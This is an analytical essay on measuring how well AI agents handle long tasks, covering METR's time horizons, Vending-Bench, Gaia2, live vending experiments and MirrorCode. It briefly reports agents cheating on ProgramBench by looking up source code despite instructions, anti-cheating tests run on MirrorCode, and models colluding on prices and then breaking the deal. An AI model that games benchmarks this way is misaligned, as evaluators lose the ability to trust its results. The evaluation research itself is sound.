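| 10 days | 2% |

After ten days, an average of 3.7 facts will have changed at least once. Leaving out these changes has little effect on the realism of a test that lasts a few hours, but it makes a test of ten days' work much less realistic.

The numbers depend heavily on assuming that the facts change independently. If one client's decision determines all 20 facts, they change together, and the plan has an 82% chance of lasting ten days. Most real plans probably fall between these extremes. Some changes also don't affect the result.

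Facts go out of date in calendar time, so a fast agent is less exposed to change than a person. An agent that ran continuously and worked four times as fast as a person would finish ten eight-hour days of work in 20 hours. The probability that all 20 facts would hold throughout is about 71%. But this advantage disappears if the agent has to wait for a delivery or a reply.

An agent can also recheck the facts. If it does so every morning, there is a 67% chance that its information is still correct at the end of the day, however long the project lasts. But the agent has to realise that it needs to check. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to assume they already knew how to do a task and reconsidered only after they failed. In one task, agents could read a document explaining how to use a programming interface, but they typically guessed the commands and opened the document only after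 an error, and an outdated price may not produce an error.

Another reason scarce resources and irreversible mistakes matter more in longer work is that an agent has more chances to make a mistake it can't undo. In a test that lets it go back, an agent that makes a mistake in the first hour loses only time. If it can't go back, it has to work around the mistake in everything it does afterwards.

### A simulated vending machine business

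*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a changing environment in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent orders products by email and tells a second agent to do physical tasks such as restocking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the decisions are simple but runs exceed 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process).

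Every model had runs that went wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. In the shortest run by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its instructions to restock the machine produced errors. It looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that it was closing the business because of "complete system failure", and later sent an emergency email about fees charged after the closure. This failure began with a delivery the agent had to wait for, which a static environment would not contain.

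Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, summarises the paper as finding no clear link between these breakdowns and the amount of text in the model's working memory. Agents also had unlimited external memory, so more storage would probably not have prevented the breakdowns.

The business in Vending-Bench does change, but *ARE* (2025), a paper about a simulation platform, explains that time advances only when the agent acts and that new events, such as customer purchases, arrive together each simulated morning. An agent can therefore think about a price for as long as it likes without missing a sale.

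Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, later made it harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the additions as adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's money balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, and Epoch AI notes that even the top models reach only a small fraction of this. The estimate assumes a profit of $206 a day for 302 days and is not based on a person's results in the simulation.

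In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* described a version with three competing machines on a busy San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 each ran one machine and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182.

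Opus 5's balance can't be compared with the $63,000 estimate, which is for a business without these rivals. The balance also depends on how the other two models played. A business with competitors is more realistic, but its results are harder to attribute to one model.

*AutoVend*, a benchmark published in October 2026, adds a network of machines. Stock in the shared warehouse can't be sold until it is in a machine, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that managed the inventory by fixed rules. The simulated market was therefore manageable, although the people who wrote the rules may have known things about it that the agents had to find out. *AutoVend* also mentions two recent benchmarks for online sellers. MerchantBench gives feedback after varying delays, and E-Commerce Bench has several shops that share inventory and receive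 their payments late.

A low balance in any of these businesses could come from outdated information, but also from poor arithmetic, bad pricing or forgetting a plan. To isolate the effect of changes in the environment, an evaluator would have to run the same tasks with and without them.

### Events that arrive while the agent works

Meta's benchmark *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It tests agents on 1,120 scenarios in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a message may arrive before the model has finished.

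In one scenario, the user is going to view a property with a friend, and the agent must update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. In another, the agent asks colleagues who is supposed to order a cab and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

When an agent's action changes something, a program checks it against the required actions, their order and their timing. Agents can look things up as often as they like without penalty. The program matched human labels on 98% of 450 runs, so a changing environment can still be scored fairly reliably.

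The table shows the percentage of scenarios that five set-ups completed. GPT-5 appears three times, with different amounts of reasoning before each action.

| Model | Long series of actions | Search | Adapting to events | Deadlines | Noise | Working through other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 26.2 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 64.2 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 |
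| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 79.6 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 |

More reasoning made GPT-5 much better at long series of actions but worse at meeting deadlines. Froger and colleagues then repeated the deadline scenarios without counting the time the model took to generate text. The success rate of GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could evidently work out the right actions in about a third of the scenarios but acted too late. Because GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 only when generation time wasn't counted, anyone using that version of the test to choose between them for time-sensitive work would have picked the wrong one. Some failures may be due to the agent set-up, which allowed only one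 action at a time although some scenarios required several at once.

For the noise test, Froger and colleagues added random tool failures and irrelevant events, such as spam emails, to existing scenarios. GPT-5 with high reasoning completed an average of 48.2% of scenarios across the five main groups, but only 35.4% of the noisy ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 37.6% to 27.7%. These drops of 10 to 13 points are approximate because the noisy scenarios came from a smaller subset.

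In the last column of the table, other agents replace the apps, and the main agent has to send them instructions. In a smaller test of these scenarios, an all-Llama 4 Maverick team (a weaker Meta model) completed 8.5%, and an all-Claude Sonnet 4 team completed 29.3%. The two mixed teams completed 16.2% and 18.3%. An agent's success depends partly on the agents it works with, which METR's tasks can't show. All of these agents were trying to help, so the result doesn't show how a model copes with opponents.

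The June 2026 version of Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, which relies on self-reported results, had no submissions after September 2025, and GPT-5 was still first with 42.1% overall. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual version of Gaia2 from August, leaves out deadlines, noise and other agents for now. This is apparently because leading agents were still furthest from mastering these three, even in English, but the paper is ambiguous on this point and gives no scores for them.

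Gaia2 also stops each run after 200 steps, so it shows how agents handle change over a short period. Vending-Bench covers a year, but the agent can take as long as it wants over each decision.

### Real shops run by agents

In a live run, the agent works in real time with real customers and real money. Andon Labs has also run real vending machines, including one in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs describes this collaboration with Anthropic, called Project Vend, as Andon Labs' flagship live experiment. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines, six language models, more than 500 human users and over $14,000 in total sales.

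These are sales, not profits, according to the report. An agent can sell a lot by charging less than it paid, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the agents ran the business. They also can't be used to rank the six models, because a model with a machine in a busy office would sell more than an equally good model in a quiet one. A comparison would require several models to run the same shop in turn, preferably more than once, and a person to run it as a control.

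In another live experiment, one agent ran a large kiosk in a newspaper's offices with a starting balance of $1,000, and a second acted as the chief executive. The first agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism reports that these purchases drove it into financial ruin.

The test covered a single business with one group of customers, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. There was also no control, so it is unclear how much the second agent helped or made things worse. A human shopkeeper under pressure from the same customers would probably not have bought the fish, but might still have lost money.

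Live runs are useful for finding problems that a simulation's designers would not think of. Epoch AI says that Vending-Bench 2 builds on lessons from real-world deployments. A researcher can add an unexpected problem from a real shop to the simulation, then measure how often different models fail on it.

### Realism and repeatability

A static environment is practical because it gives every participant the same task. METR can time a contractor in one month, test a model in the next, and compare the two. It can also reset the environment between runs of the same model. If a benchmark used the live web, a higher score for a newer model might mean only that the relevant website had become easier to use.

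Gaia2 shows that a test environment can change during a task and still be repeatable. Annotators script events to happen at a fixed time or a set interval after another event, so every model receives the same message at the corresponding point. But a simulated friend sends only scripted replies, while a real friend might misunderstand the agent's message, ask a question or change her mind.

Simulated opponents that respond freely are more realistic, but they make each run different. Vending-Bench 2 averages five runs, each simulating a year, to reduce the effect of this variation. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it would take 20 runs per model instead of five, and long runs are expensive.

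Change also makes it harder to say how long a task is. If a shopkeeper spends ten minutes a day on orders and waits a week for a delivery, the task takes about an hour of work over seven days. A time horizon includes only the hour, although the wait makes the task difficult for an agent that forgets its orders. A final balance in Vending-Bench doesn't correspond to any number of human hours, so the results can't extend METR's curve to longer tasks.

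### Whether a live setting can help the agent

A changing environment may also make some work easier because it can reveal the agent's mistakes. A shopkeeper who sets a price too high will see sales fall, and a customer may complain about a missing delivery. In a static test, a wrong assumption can go unnoticed until the final grade. The behavior of the agents that read METR's interface document only after an error supports this argument, since they might otherwise never have opened it.

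But an agent also has to interpret the signal correctly. In the 18-day vending run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the failed attempts to restock the machine as a sign that the system was broken, when they were good evidence that the goods had not arrived.

Wang and colleagues looked for such missed evidence in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the original mistake appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The mistake typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between it and the visible failure was 67% of the run. An agent or a tool detected a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the original mistake.

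One agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake.

These results do not show that agents usually ignore evidence. The sample contains only failures, and an agent that noticed its mistake in time may have succeeded and so been left out. The language model Claude did the annotation and marked only 38 of its 96 records as high confidence. Most runs were also short. The findings do show that evidence in the environment is often not enough. Agents in LH-Bench recovered from most errors, but they could get automatic diagnoses, which a falling sales figure does not provide.

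Even an agent that notices a mistake may be unable to start again in a live setting. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the mistake was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world, and an agent restored with current software may send the same payment twice.

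## Why performance over weeks is rarely measured

To measure how well agents do work that lasts for weeks, an evaluator has to build tasks of that length, time people on them and run each agent several times. The evaluator also has to finish before a newer model replaces the one being tested.

METR's suite shows how few long tasks exist so far. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version, 31 take people eight hours or more, and only 5 take 16 hours or more. METR measured human times for just 5 of the 31. The original suite had less than half as many long tasks, but METR had measured human times for 6 of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, already described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could solve most of it.

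### Building the tasks

An evaluator can often separate an hour of work from its surroundings and describe it to a stranger, but most work that takes months involves other people, as one of the original study's main authors pointed out in METR's January 2026 post. None of METR's tasks at that time included a multi-turn conversation with a person. He therefore saw no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean that the model can replace someone who gets normal feedback from a manager for three years, or that it can do the whole job alone.

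An evaluator could have a language model play the manager, but the result would then depend partly on how helpful that manager was. Grading is also harder. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that goals may change during a long project and that people may disagree at the end about whether it went well. Employers have the same difficulty judging their own staff.

Designers also have to keep up with improving models. According to the METR author, they mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. The longest tasks in the January suite take about 30 hours, so after one year METR would need tasks of about 240 hours to stay equally far ahead of the models.

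AI systems can't yet take over this work. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

### Errors in the estimated lengths

When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who tested whether the task worked. METR's original author explained that building and timing tasks were both so expensive that the team did only as much as it needed for a sufficiently robust result. METR can revise task times, as it did in January 2026 for 26 of its original 170 tasks.

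Random errors in the estimated task lengths partly cancel out, and METR found that adding such errors had little effect on its results. If every task took half as long as METR estimates, all horizons would be halved but the doubling time would stay the same. A percentage error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the trend.

Suppose the longest AI time horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months. METR's estimates of task length are right for the one-hour tasks but may be wrong for the 16-hour ones.

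| True length of the "16-hour" tasks | Doublings in 16 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3 | 5.3 months |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 months |
| 32 hours | 5 | 3.2 months |

The same error matters much less over the whole history of the measure. There are almost 15 doublings between GPT-2's two seconds and 16 hours, so one doubling more or less changes the average doubling time by only about 7%. The METR author similarly argues that even an error related to task length would hardly affect the long-run trend. But most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, and he reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. Anyone who projects the faster recent trend to week-long or month-long tasks relies on these estimates.

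### Paying people to work for a month

Replacing the estimates with measured times would be expensive for tasks that take a month, or 167 working hours. If about half of the attempts succeed, as in METR's original study, three successful baselines would take six attempts, or about 1,000 hours. At $50 to $100 an hour, that would cost $50,000 to $100,000 per task. Thirty tasks would take about 30,000 hours, almost 12 times the 2,529 hours of baselines in the original study.

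This assumes that people who fail still work for the full 167 hours. The table also shows what happens if they give up halfway on average, or if only a quarter of attempts succeed.

| Assumption | Hours per task | Hours for 30 tasks | Pay for 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half succeed, failures run to full length | 1,000 | 30,000 | $1.5–3 million |
| Half succeed, failures stop halfway | 750 | 22,500 | $1.1–2.3 million |
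| A quarter succeed, failures run to full length | 2,000 | 60,000 | $3–6 million |

The figures leave out bonuses. In HCAST, each person who succeeded at a task earned a bonus of half their hourly rate for the average time spent on it, and the fastest earned a further bonus at their full rate for that time. The same bonuses would add about 40% to the first row.

Even an evaluator with enough money might not find people to do the tasks. Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 and expects that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to make time for it. Someone who spent 20 hours a week on a 167-hour task alongside a job would need more than eight weeks, and would spend some of that time remembering where they had stopped. To measure how long people need without AI, METR would also have to keep them from using it at any point in the task. It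 already had trouble recruiting developers willing to do half of their tasks without AI.

A company could avoid much of this cost by studying work that its employees do anyway. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents' estimated success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. But the human times are again estimates, and eight hours is much shorter than a month.

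### Criticisms of METR's human baselines

Witkin criticizes the measured times too, arguing that METR's samples are too small and too closely connected to represent software engineers in general. METR recruited the 140 people who made HCAST's 563 attempts mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin divides the 286 successful attempts in METR's original study by the 97 HCAST tasks and gets about three per task, many by the same people. He also objects that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact.

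*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, tested how much this matters by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. The confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This largely answers the objection about uncertainty, but it can't show how people outside METR's network would have performed. The reanalysis also found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that is about five months of progress.

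The METR author accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. The horizon is therefore based on the time a particular group of skilled professionals needs, and Witkin is right that "humans" is too broad a term for that group.

Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly. The bonus for finishing fastest may not have been enough to prevent this. For example, if a task takes eight hours on average and pays $80 an hour, someone who works two hours longer earns another $160. If the bonus is $640, they come out ahead on average unless the extra time reduces their chance of winning it by more than 25 percentage points. Among four equally good people, each has only a 25% chance of winning, so none of them would lose money on average by taking the extra two hours. On the other hand, METR asks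 people to finish as quickly as possible, and a contractor with other paid work waiting has no reason to take longer. Hourly pay probably makes the measured times somewhat too long, but nobody has measured by how much.

METR's decision to leave out failed attempts lowers its estimates of how long tasks take. The METR author says people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If METR treated a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours, its estimates would be higher. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's use of the geometric mean also lowers the estimates, since the ordinary average would be about 25% higher.

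Failed attempts would probably be a bigger problem in month-long tasks, because the people who need the most time are also likely to give up. Suppose three people finish in 120 hours and three stop after 160. METR would record a length of 120 hours, although half the group worked longer than that without finishing.

Some of METR's defenders reply that errors in the human times don't matter much if they affect all tasks by the same proportion, since the trend stays the same. Witkin doubts that they do, pointing out that METR's own maintainers were much faster than its contractors on internal issues. He expects that using specialists would reduce the times for long tasks more than for short ones, which would mean growth is slower than METR reports. However, the contractors' extra time on those issues looked more like a fixed amount, which would inflate the times for short tasks the most and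 make METR's reported growth rate too low.

ErnestScribbler identifies another possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the measured times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and growth would again be faster than it seems. METR's public data are not enough to test this, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for more.

The long-run trend changed little in the reanalysis, so Witkin's conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved" is too strong for that trend. The length of any one horizon is much less certain, and neither side has timed people on month-long tasks.

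### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

The number of tasks also limits how precisely an evaluator can measure a success rate. Suppose a model's true success rate on month-long tasks is 50%, and it attempts n independent tasks once each. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/n)

With five tasks, the margin of error is 44 percentage points either way, so the result could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 94%. With 30 tasks the margin is 18 points, and the evaluator would need 96 tasks to reduce it to 10. The formula is only approximate for a sample as small as five, but an exact calculation also shows a wide spread, with a 37.5% chance that the model will solve at most one of the five tasks or at least four of them.

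METR's fitted curve also uses results from shorter tasks, which reduces the uncertainty if the curve has the right shape. But once a model solves nearly all the short tasks, those results provide little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours (since corrected) to 8 or 20 hours. Including more long tasks reduces the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate in the original suite to 2.3 times in the January suite.

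Running the same tasks again helps much less, because an agent tends to get the same result each time, as GPT-5 did on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If it succeeded half the time on the remaining third, the correlation between two runs of the same task, ρ, would be 2/3. With k runs of each of n tasks, the margin of error is

1.96 × 0.5 × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/(nk))

| Number of tasks | One run each | Six runs each | Unlimited runs |
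|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 points | 37 points | 36 points |
| 30 | 18 points | 15 points | 15 points |

Running 30 tasks once each gives a much better estimate of a model's performance on tasks of a given length than running five tasks six times each, although both require 30 runs. With unlimited runs of the same five tasks, the evaluator would know exactly how well the model does on them, but still very little about how well it does on other tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian include a correlation between runs in their statistical model for this reason.

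The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 somewhat similar tasks. A model that can do one task in a family is more likely to succeed at the others, so 30 versions of the same month-long project would provide much less evidence than 30 independent tasks.

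Measuring higher reliability would require even more tasks. The METR author estimates that a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths. At 1,000 hours of human work per task, 300 month-long tasks would need 300,000 hours. Almost all the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of them were impossible to solve.

### Running agents on a limited budget

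Computing for the agents also costs money. If an evaluator capped spending on each run at a person's pay for 167 hours, the cap would be about $8,350 to $16,700. Six runs on each of 30 tasks could then cost $1.5 million to $3 million, as much as the human baselines. The evaluator would pay for the human baselines only once but would have to pay for agent runs again with every new model.

A lower spending limit saves money but can make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose an agent would complete 70% of month-long tasks with an unlimited budget, but 40% of its successful runs would cost more than the limit. Its measured success rate would be 42%, so the evaluator would conclude that the agent's 50% horizon is less than a month, even though it is longer.

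Applying the same limit to every task affects the longest tasks most, because they usually require more text and more actions. This makes success rates fall too steeply with task length and can hide recent progress on long tasks. METR tries to catch this by checking after the runs whether the model had enough tokens. An evaluator can also raise the limit and see whether the success rate keeps improving. If it doesn't, the agent is failing for some other reason, such as repeating the same mistake.

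Some companies spend much more on agents than the $30 to $150 per project that the Remote Labor Index allowed. TechRadar reported that OpenAI researchers' median spending on coding agents reached $2,400 a day in October 2026, and that the heaviest tenth of users spent at least $23,000. These are not costs per task, since a researcher may have several agents working on different tasks, but a low limit still may not reflect how companies use agents. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, described in the next section, gives agents much larger budgets.

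A small budget is appropriate for testing whether an agent can do a job for that price, but it is a mistake to treat the result as the most the agent can do.

The software used to run an agent can also change its result. When METR switched from its own system, Vivaria, to one called Inspect, it tested five models on the same tasks with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Some of this variation was random, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. If an evaluator changes systems during a long project, it may have to repeat expensive runs to keep the results comparable.

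### Finishing before the next model

METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. According to Epoch AI, the median time a model stays in the lead is seven weeks. Even if METR starts on the day of release, 14% to 29% of that time passes before it has a result.

Longer tasks don't necessarily make an evaluation take much longer. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would need about 42 hours for a 167-hour task, and METR can run many tasks at once. But if a task includes four weeks of waiting for deliveries or replies, the agent can't shorten the wait. With one to two weeks for preparation and checks, the evaluation would take five to six weeks. If a fault then forced METR to start again, the model would probably no longer be the leading one by the time the results were ready.

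METR already skips some models. On its measurements page, it lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon and says it has limited capacity. METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and published its updated plot 28 weeks later, on 20 November. That gap is four times Epoch AI's median.

A late result can still show the long-run trend, because METR plots each model by release date, but it is less useful to a company deciding how much work to give its newest model. Evaluators can also lose access to old models. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because it had lost access to some of the others. An evaluator that builds month-long tasks in 2027 may therefore be unable to test 2024 models on them, and would have to wait for several new releases before it could measure a trend.

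## The weeks-long tests that exist

Epoch AI and METR avoided much of this expense with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. The original program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to grade the work by hand. The developers also estimated how long people would take instead of timing them. METR funded the project and helped develop it. Rein (2026) announced preliminary results in April in *MirrorCode*, claiming in the subtitle "evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". The full benchmark followed in June.

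### How MirrorCode works

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 programs, including small command-line utilities, bioinformatics software, interpreters for programming languages, and tools for cryptography and compression. The agent can run the original program with any input and see what it prints, but can't read the program file. It also gets the documentation and some example tests. It has no internet access and can't use outside libraries, so it has to design and write the whole program itself.

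Cutting off internet access helps prevent cheating in this kind of test. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents similar rebuilding tasks with internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of AI judges still flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the four models, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code.

Each MirrorCode program has hundreds or thousands of tests. To pass one, the new program must print exactly the same text as the original. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. The agent can run the visible tests at any point, but on average 34% of the tests stay hidden, so an agent that merely stored the answers to the visible ones would fail. Epoch AI scores the finished code in a separate environment without the original program, so that the code can't pass by calling the original. To check these protections, Epoch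 AI told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

MirrorCode also has much larger budgets than most software benchmarks, which often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. Its current leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs. Each model rebuilds every program in two languages, usually Go and Ada (Ada has much less public code), with three attempts in each language. That makes 90 runs per model, each limited to seven days and 10 billion tokens. The original evaluation covered all 25 programs and had no time limit, so its scores can't be compared directly with those on the leaderboard.

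### What the agents rebuilt

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a set of tools for working with evolutionary trees. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours of running time for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one, an unusual case in a command that edits dates. This leaves gotree unsolved under MirrorCode's rule, but Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, and one rare fault in a 16,000-line program would not stop most people from using it.

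Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes further results in the newsletter *Import AI 466*. Agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and came within 1% on another four. Only ten programs are in the small group, so at least seven of the 17 were medium or large. Counting a program after one success is a generous standard, because agents with a 10% chance of success on each attempt have an 88% chance of at least one perfect rebuild in 20 attempts.

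The average solve rates are lower. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The July 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* still gave 56% as the best score, a score that predates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

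Small programs probably account for much of the 56%. All the tested models could reliably rebuild small ones such as `uuid`. If the score gives all 25 programs equal weight and Opus 4.7 always rebuilt the ten small ones, it succeeded in only about 27% of its attempts at the other 15.

The hardest program was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Agents also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email. Even failed versions usually passed at least 90% of the tests.

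The results for the largest programs are less clear. The Decoder says no model solved any task in the large group, while Clark quotes a statement that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Both could be right if pkl is in the medium group. Line count is a poor guide to difficulty here anyway, since another program on the list has 87,000 lines but only selects and reorders a table's columns.

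One run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Epoch AI did not give the program or the result in its announcement. If The Decoder is right about the large group, the run probably failed. The run therefore shows that an agent can keep working for 19 days, but not that its work was still good at the end. The current leaderboard has a seven-day limit, which would have stopped this run.

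### From gotree to weeks of work in general

The gotree result can support a much broader claim than the one in Rein's subtitle:

1. A person would need weeks to rebuild gotree.
2. An agent rebuilt it without human help.
3. Rebuilding gotree takes the same abilities as other work that takes people weeks.
4. AI agents can therefore do work that takes people weeks.

Rein claimed only that AI can do "some" long coding tasks. The human estimate and the agent's success are enough to support that claim. The broader conclusion also depends on gotree being representative, which is much harder to defend. A METR researcher said in April that the MirrorCode tasks had turned out to be less representative of the tasks in METR's current suite, and that models had already partly saturated them during development.

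The estimate of how long a person would take is wide but probably good enough for the narrower claim. Its upper end is 8.5 times its lower end. That is about three doublings, or a year of progress if horizons double every four months. But the lower end, two weeks, is 80 working hours, which is five times METR's 16-hour ceiling. Even if the true figure were half that, gotree would take a person a full working week.

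An agent writes code much faster than a person, so the estimate may overstate how hard the task is for the agent. One success doesn't establish a time horizon of weeks, especially since Epoch AI picked gotree because the result was so good.

### A finished program as the specification

In an ordinary weeks-long software project, people often decide what they want as they go. An agent in MirrorCode instead tries to reproduce a program that already exists. Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user chooses a certain option. Unlike a product manager's answers, the program's output is immediate and definite, and it doesn't change during the project.

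The agent still has to work out which questions to ask. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *E2E-SWE* that finding out everything a program must do can be harder than writing the code. Their benchmark removes this difficulty by stating all the required behaviour in advance. Clark thinks the more important result of MirrorCode is the ability to learn about unfamiliar software from its inputs and outputs. The result is therefore some evidence that agents can acquire missing context themselves, at least where a program holds all of it and they can query the program without limit.

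The environment is also static, so even the 19-day run did not test whether an agent would notice that its earlier work had become outdated.

### The same model without ready-made tests

ProgramBench gives a rough idea of how much MirrorCode's visible tests help. In its 200 rebuilding tasks, the agent again gets the original program and its documentation, but all the tests are hidden. Yang and colleagues tested nine models, including Opus 4.7, and none fully rebuilt any program. Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

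Program size doesn't explain this. Some of the programs are huge, such as the video software FFmpeg, but the median has about 8,600 lines of code, roughly half as many as gotree. Time limits don't explain it either. Agents had up to six hours, and in 98% of runs they submitted before reaching a limit. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per task, compared with $251 on gotree.

The agents in ProgramBench could have written their own tests by running the original program and their new version on the same inputs. But they had to think of the right inputs, and they had no list of failures to show that the work was unfinished. In MirrorCode, an agent can see that, for example, 40 tests still fail and continue until none do. This probably explains much of the difference, although the two benchmarks also use different programs, budgets and agent software. An agent given a new project without a test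 suite would probably face conditions closer to those of ProgramBench.

A rebuilt program can also pass exact-output tests while being very slow or hard to maintain. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had three code files or fewer, while the original programs had a median of 15. MirrorCode's solutions may be better organised, but the benchmark's score doesn't measure organisation.

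### Whether gotree is one long task

A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter of 26 June 2026 objected that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, so the agent can divide the work into small pieces. With 16,000 lines and 40 commands, gotree averages about 400 lines per command. If each command were independent, rebuilding it would be more like doing 40 short tasks than one long task.

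Epoch AI's description of the benchmark suggests the opposite, since the agent has to design the whole program without seeing how the original was organised. The commands in gotree all work on the same kind of tree, so they presumably need shared code to read, store and write it. A mistake in that code would affect many commands.

The test results suggest that the programs fall somewhere in between. If each part depended strictly on the one before, an early mistake would ruin most of what followed, yet failed versions usually pass at least 90% of the tests. But agents can run the visible tests, so they can find and repair the most damaging mistakes first. The parts of a program with a high pass rate may therefore still depend on each other, but the high rate shows that the remaining faults were mostly separate from the rest of the program.

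### Source code in the training data

MirrorCode's programs are open source, so models have probably seen the original code during training. This data contamination could let an agent recall a solution instead of working it out.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it may have contributed. Epoch AI also expects the abilities to carry over to unseen code, but the comparison doesn't show how much lower the 56% would have been for programs that no model had seen. An agent might also remember how a program is designed without being able to reproduce its code.

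Ding and colleagues measured copying more directly on 186 tasks based on public software. They divided each agent's code into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and calculated the share that also appeared in the original:

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

Here G₁₂ is the collection of 12-token sequences in the generated code, and R₁₂ is the collection in the reference code. A containment of 98% means that almost all of the 12-token sequences in the agent's code also appear in the reference code.

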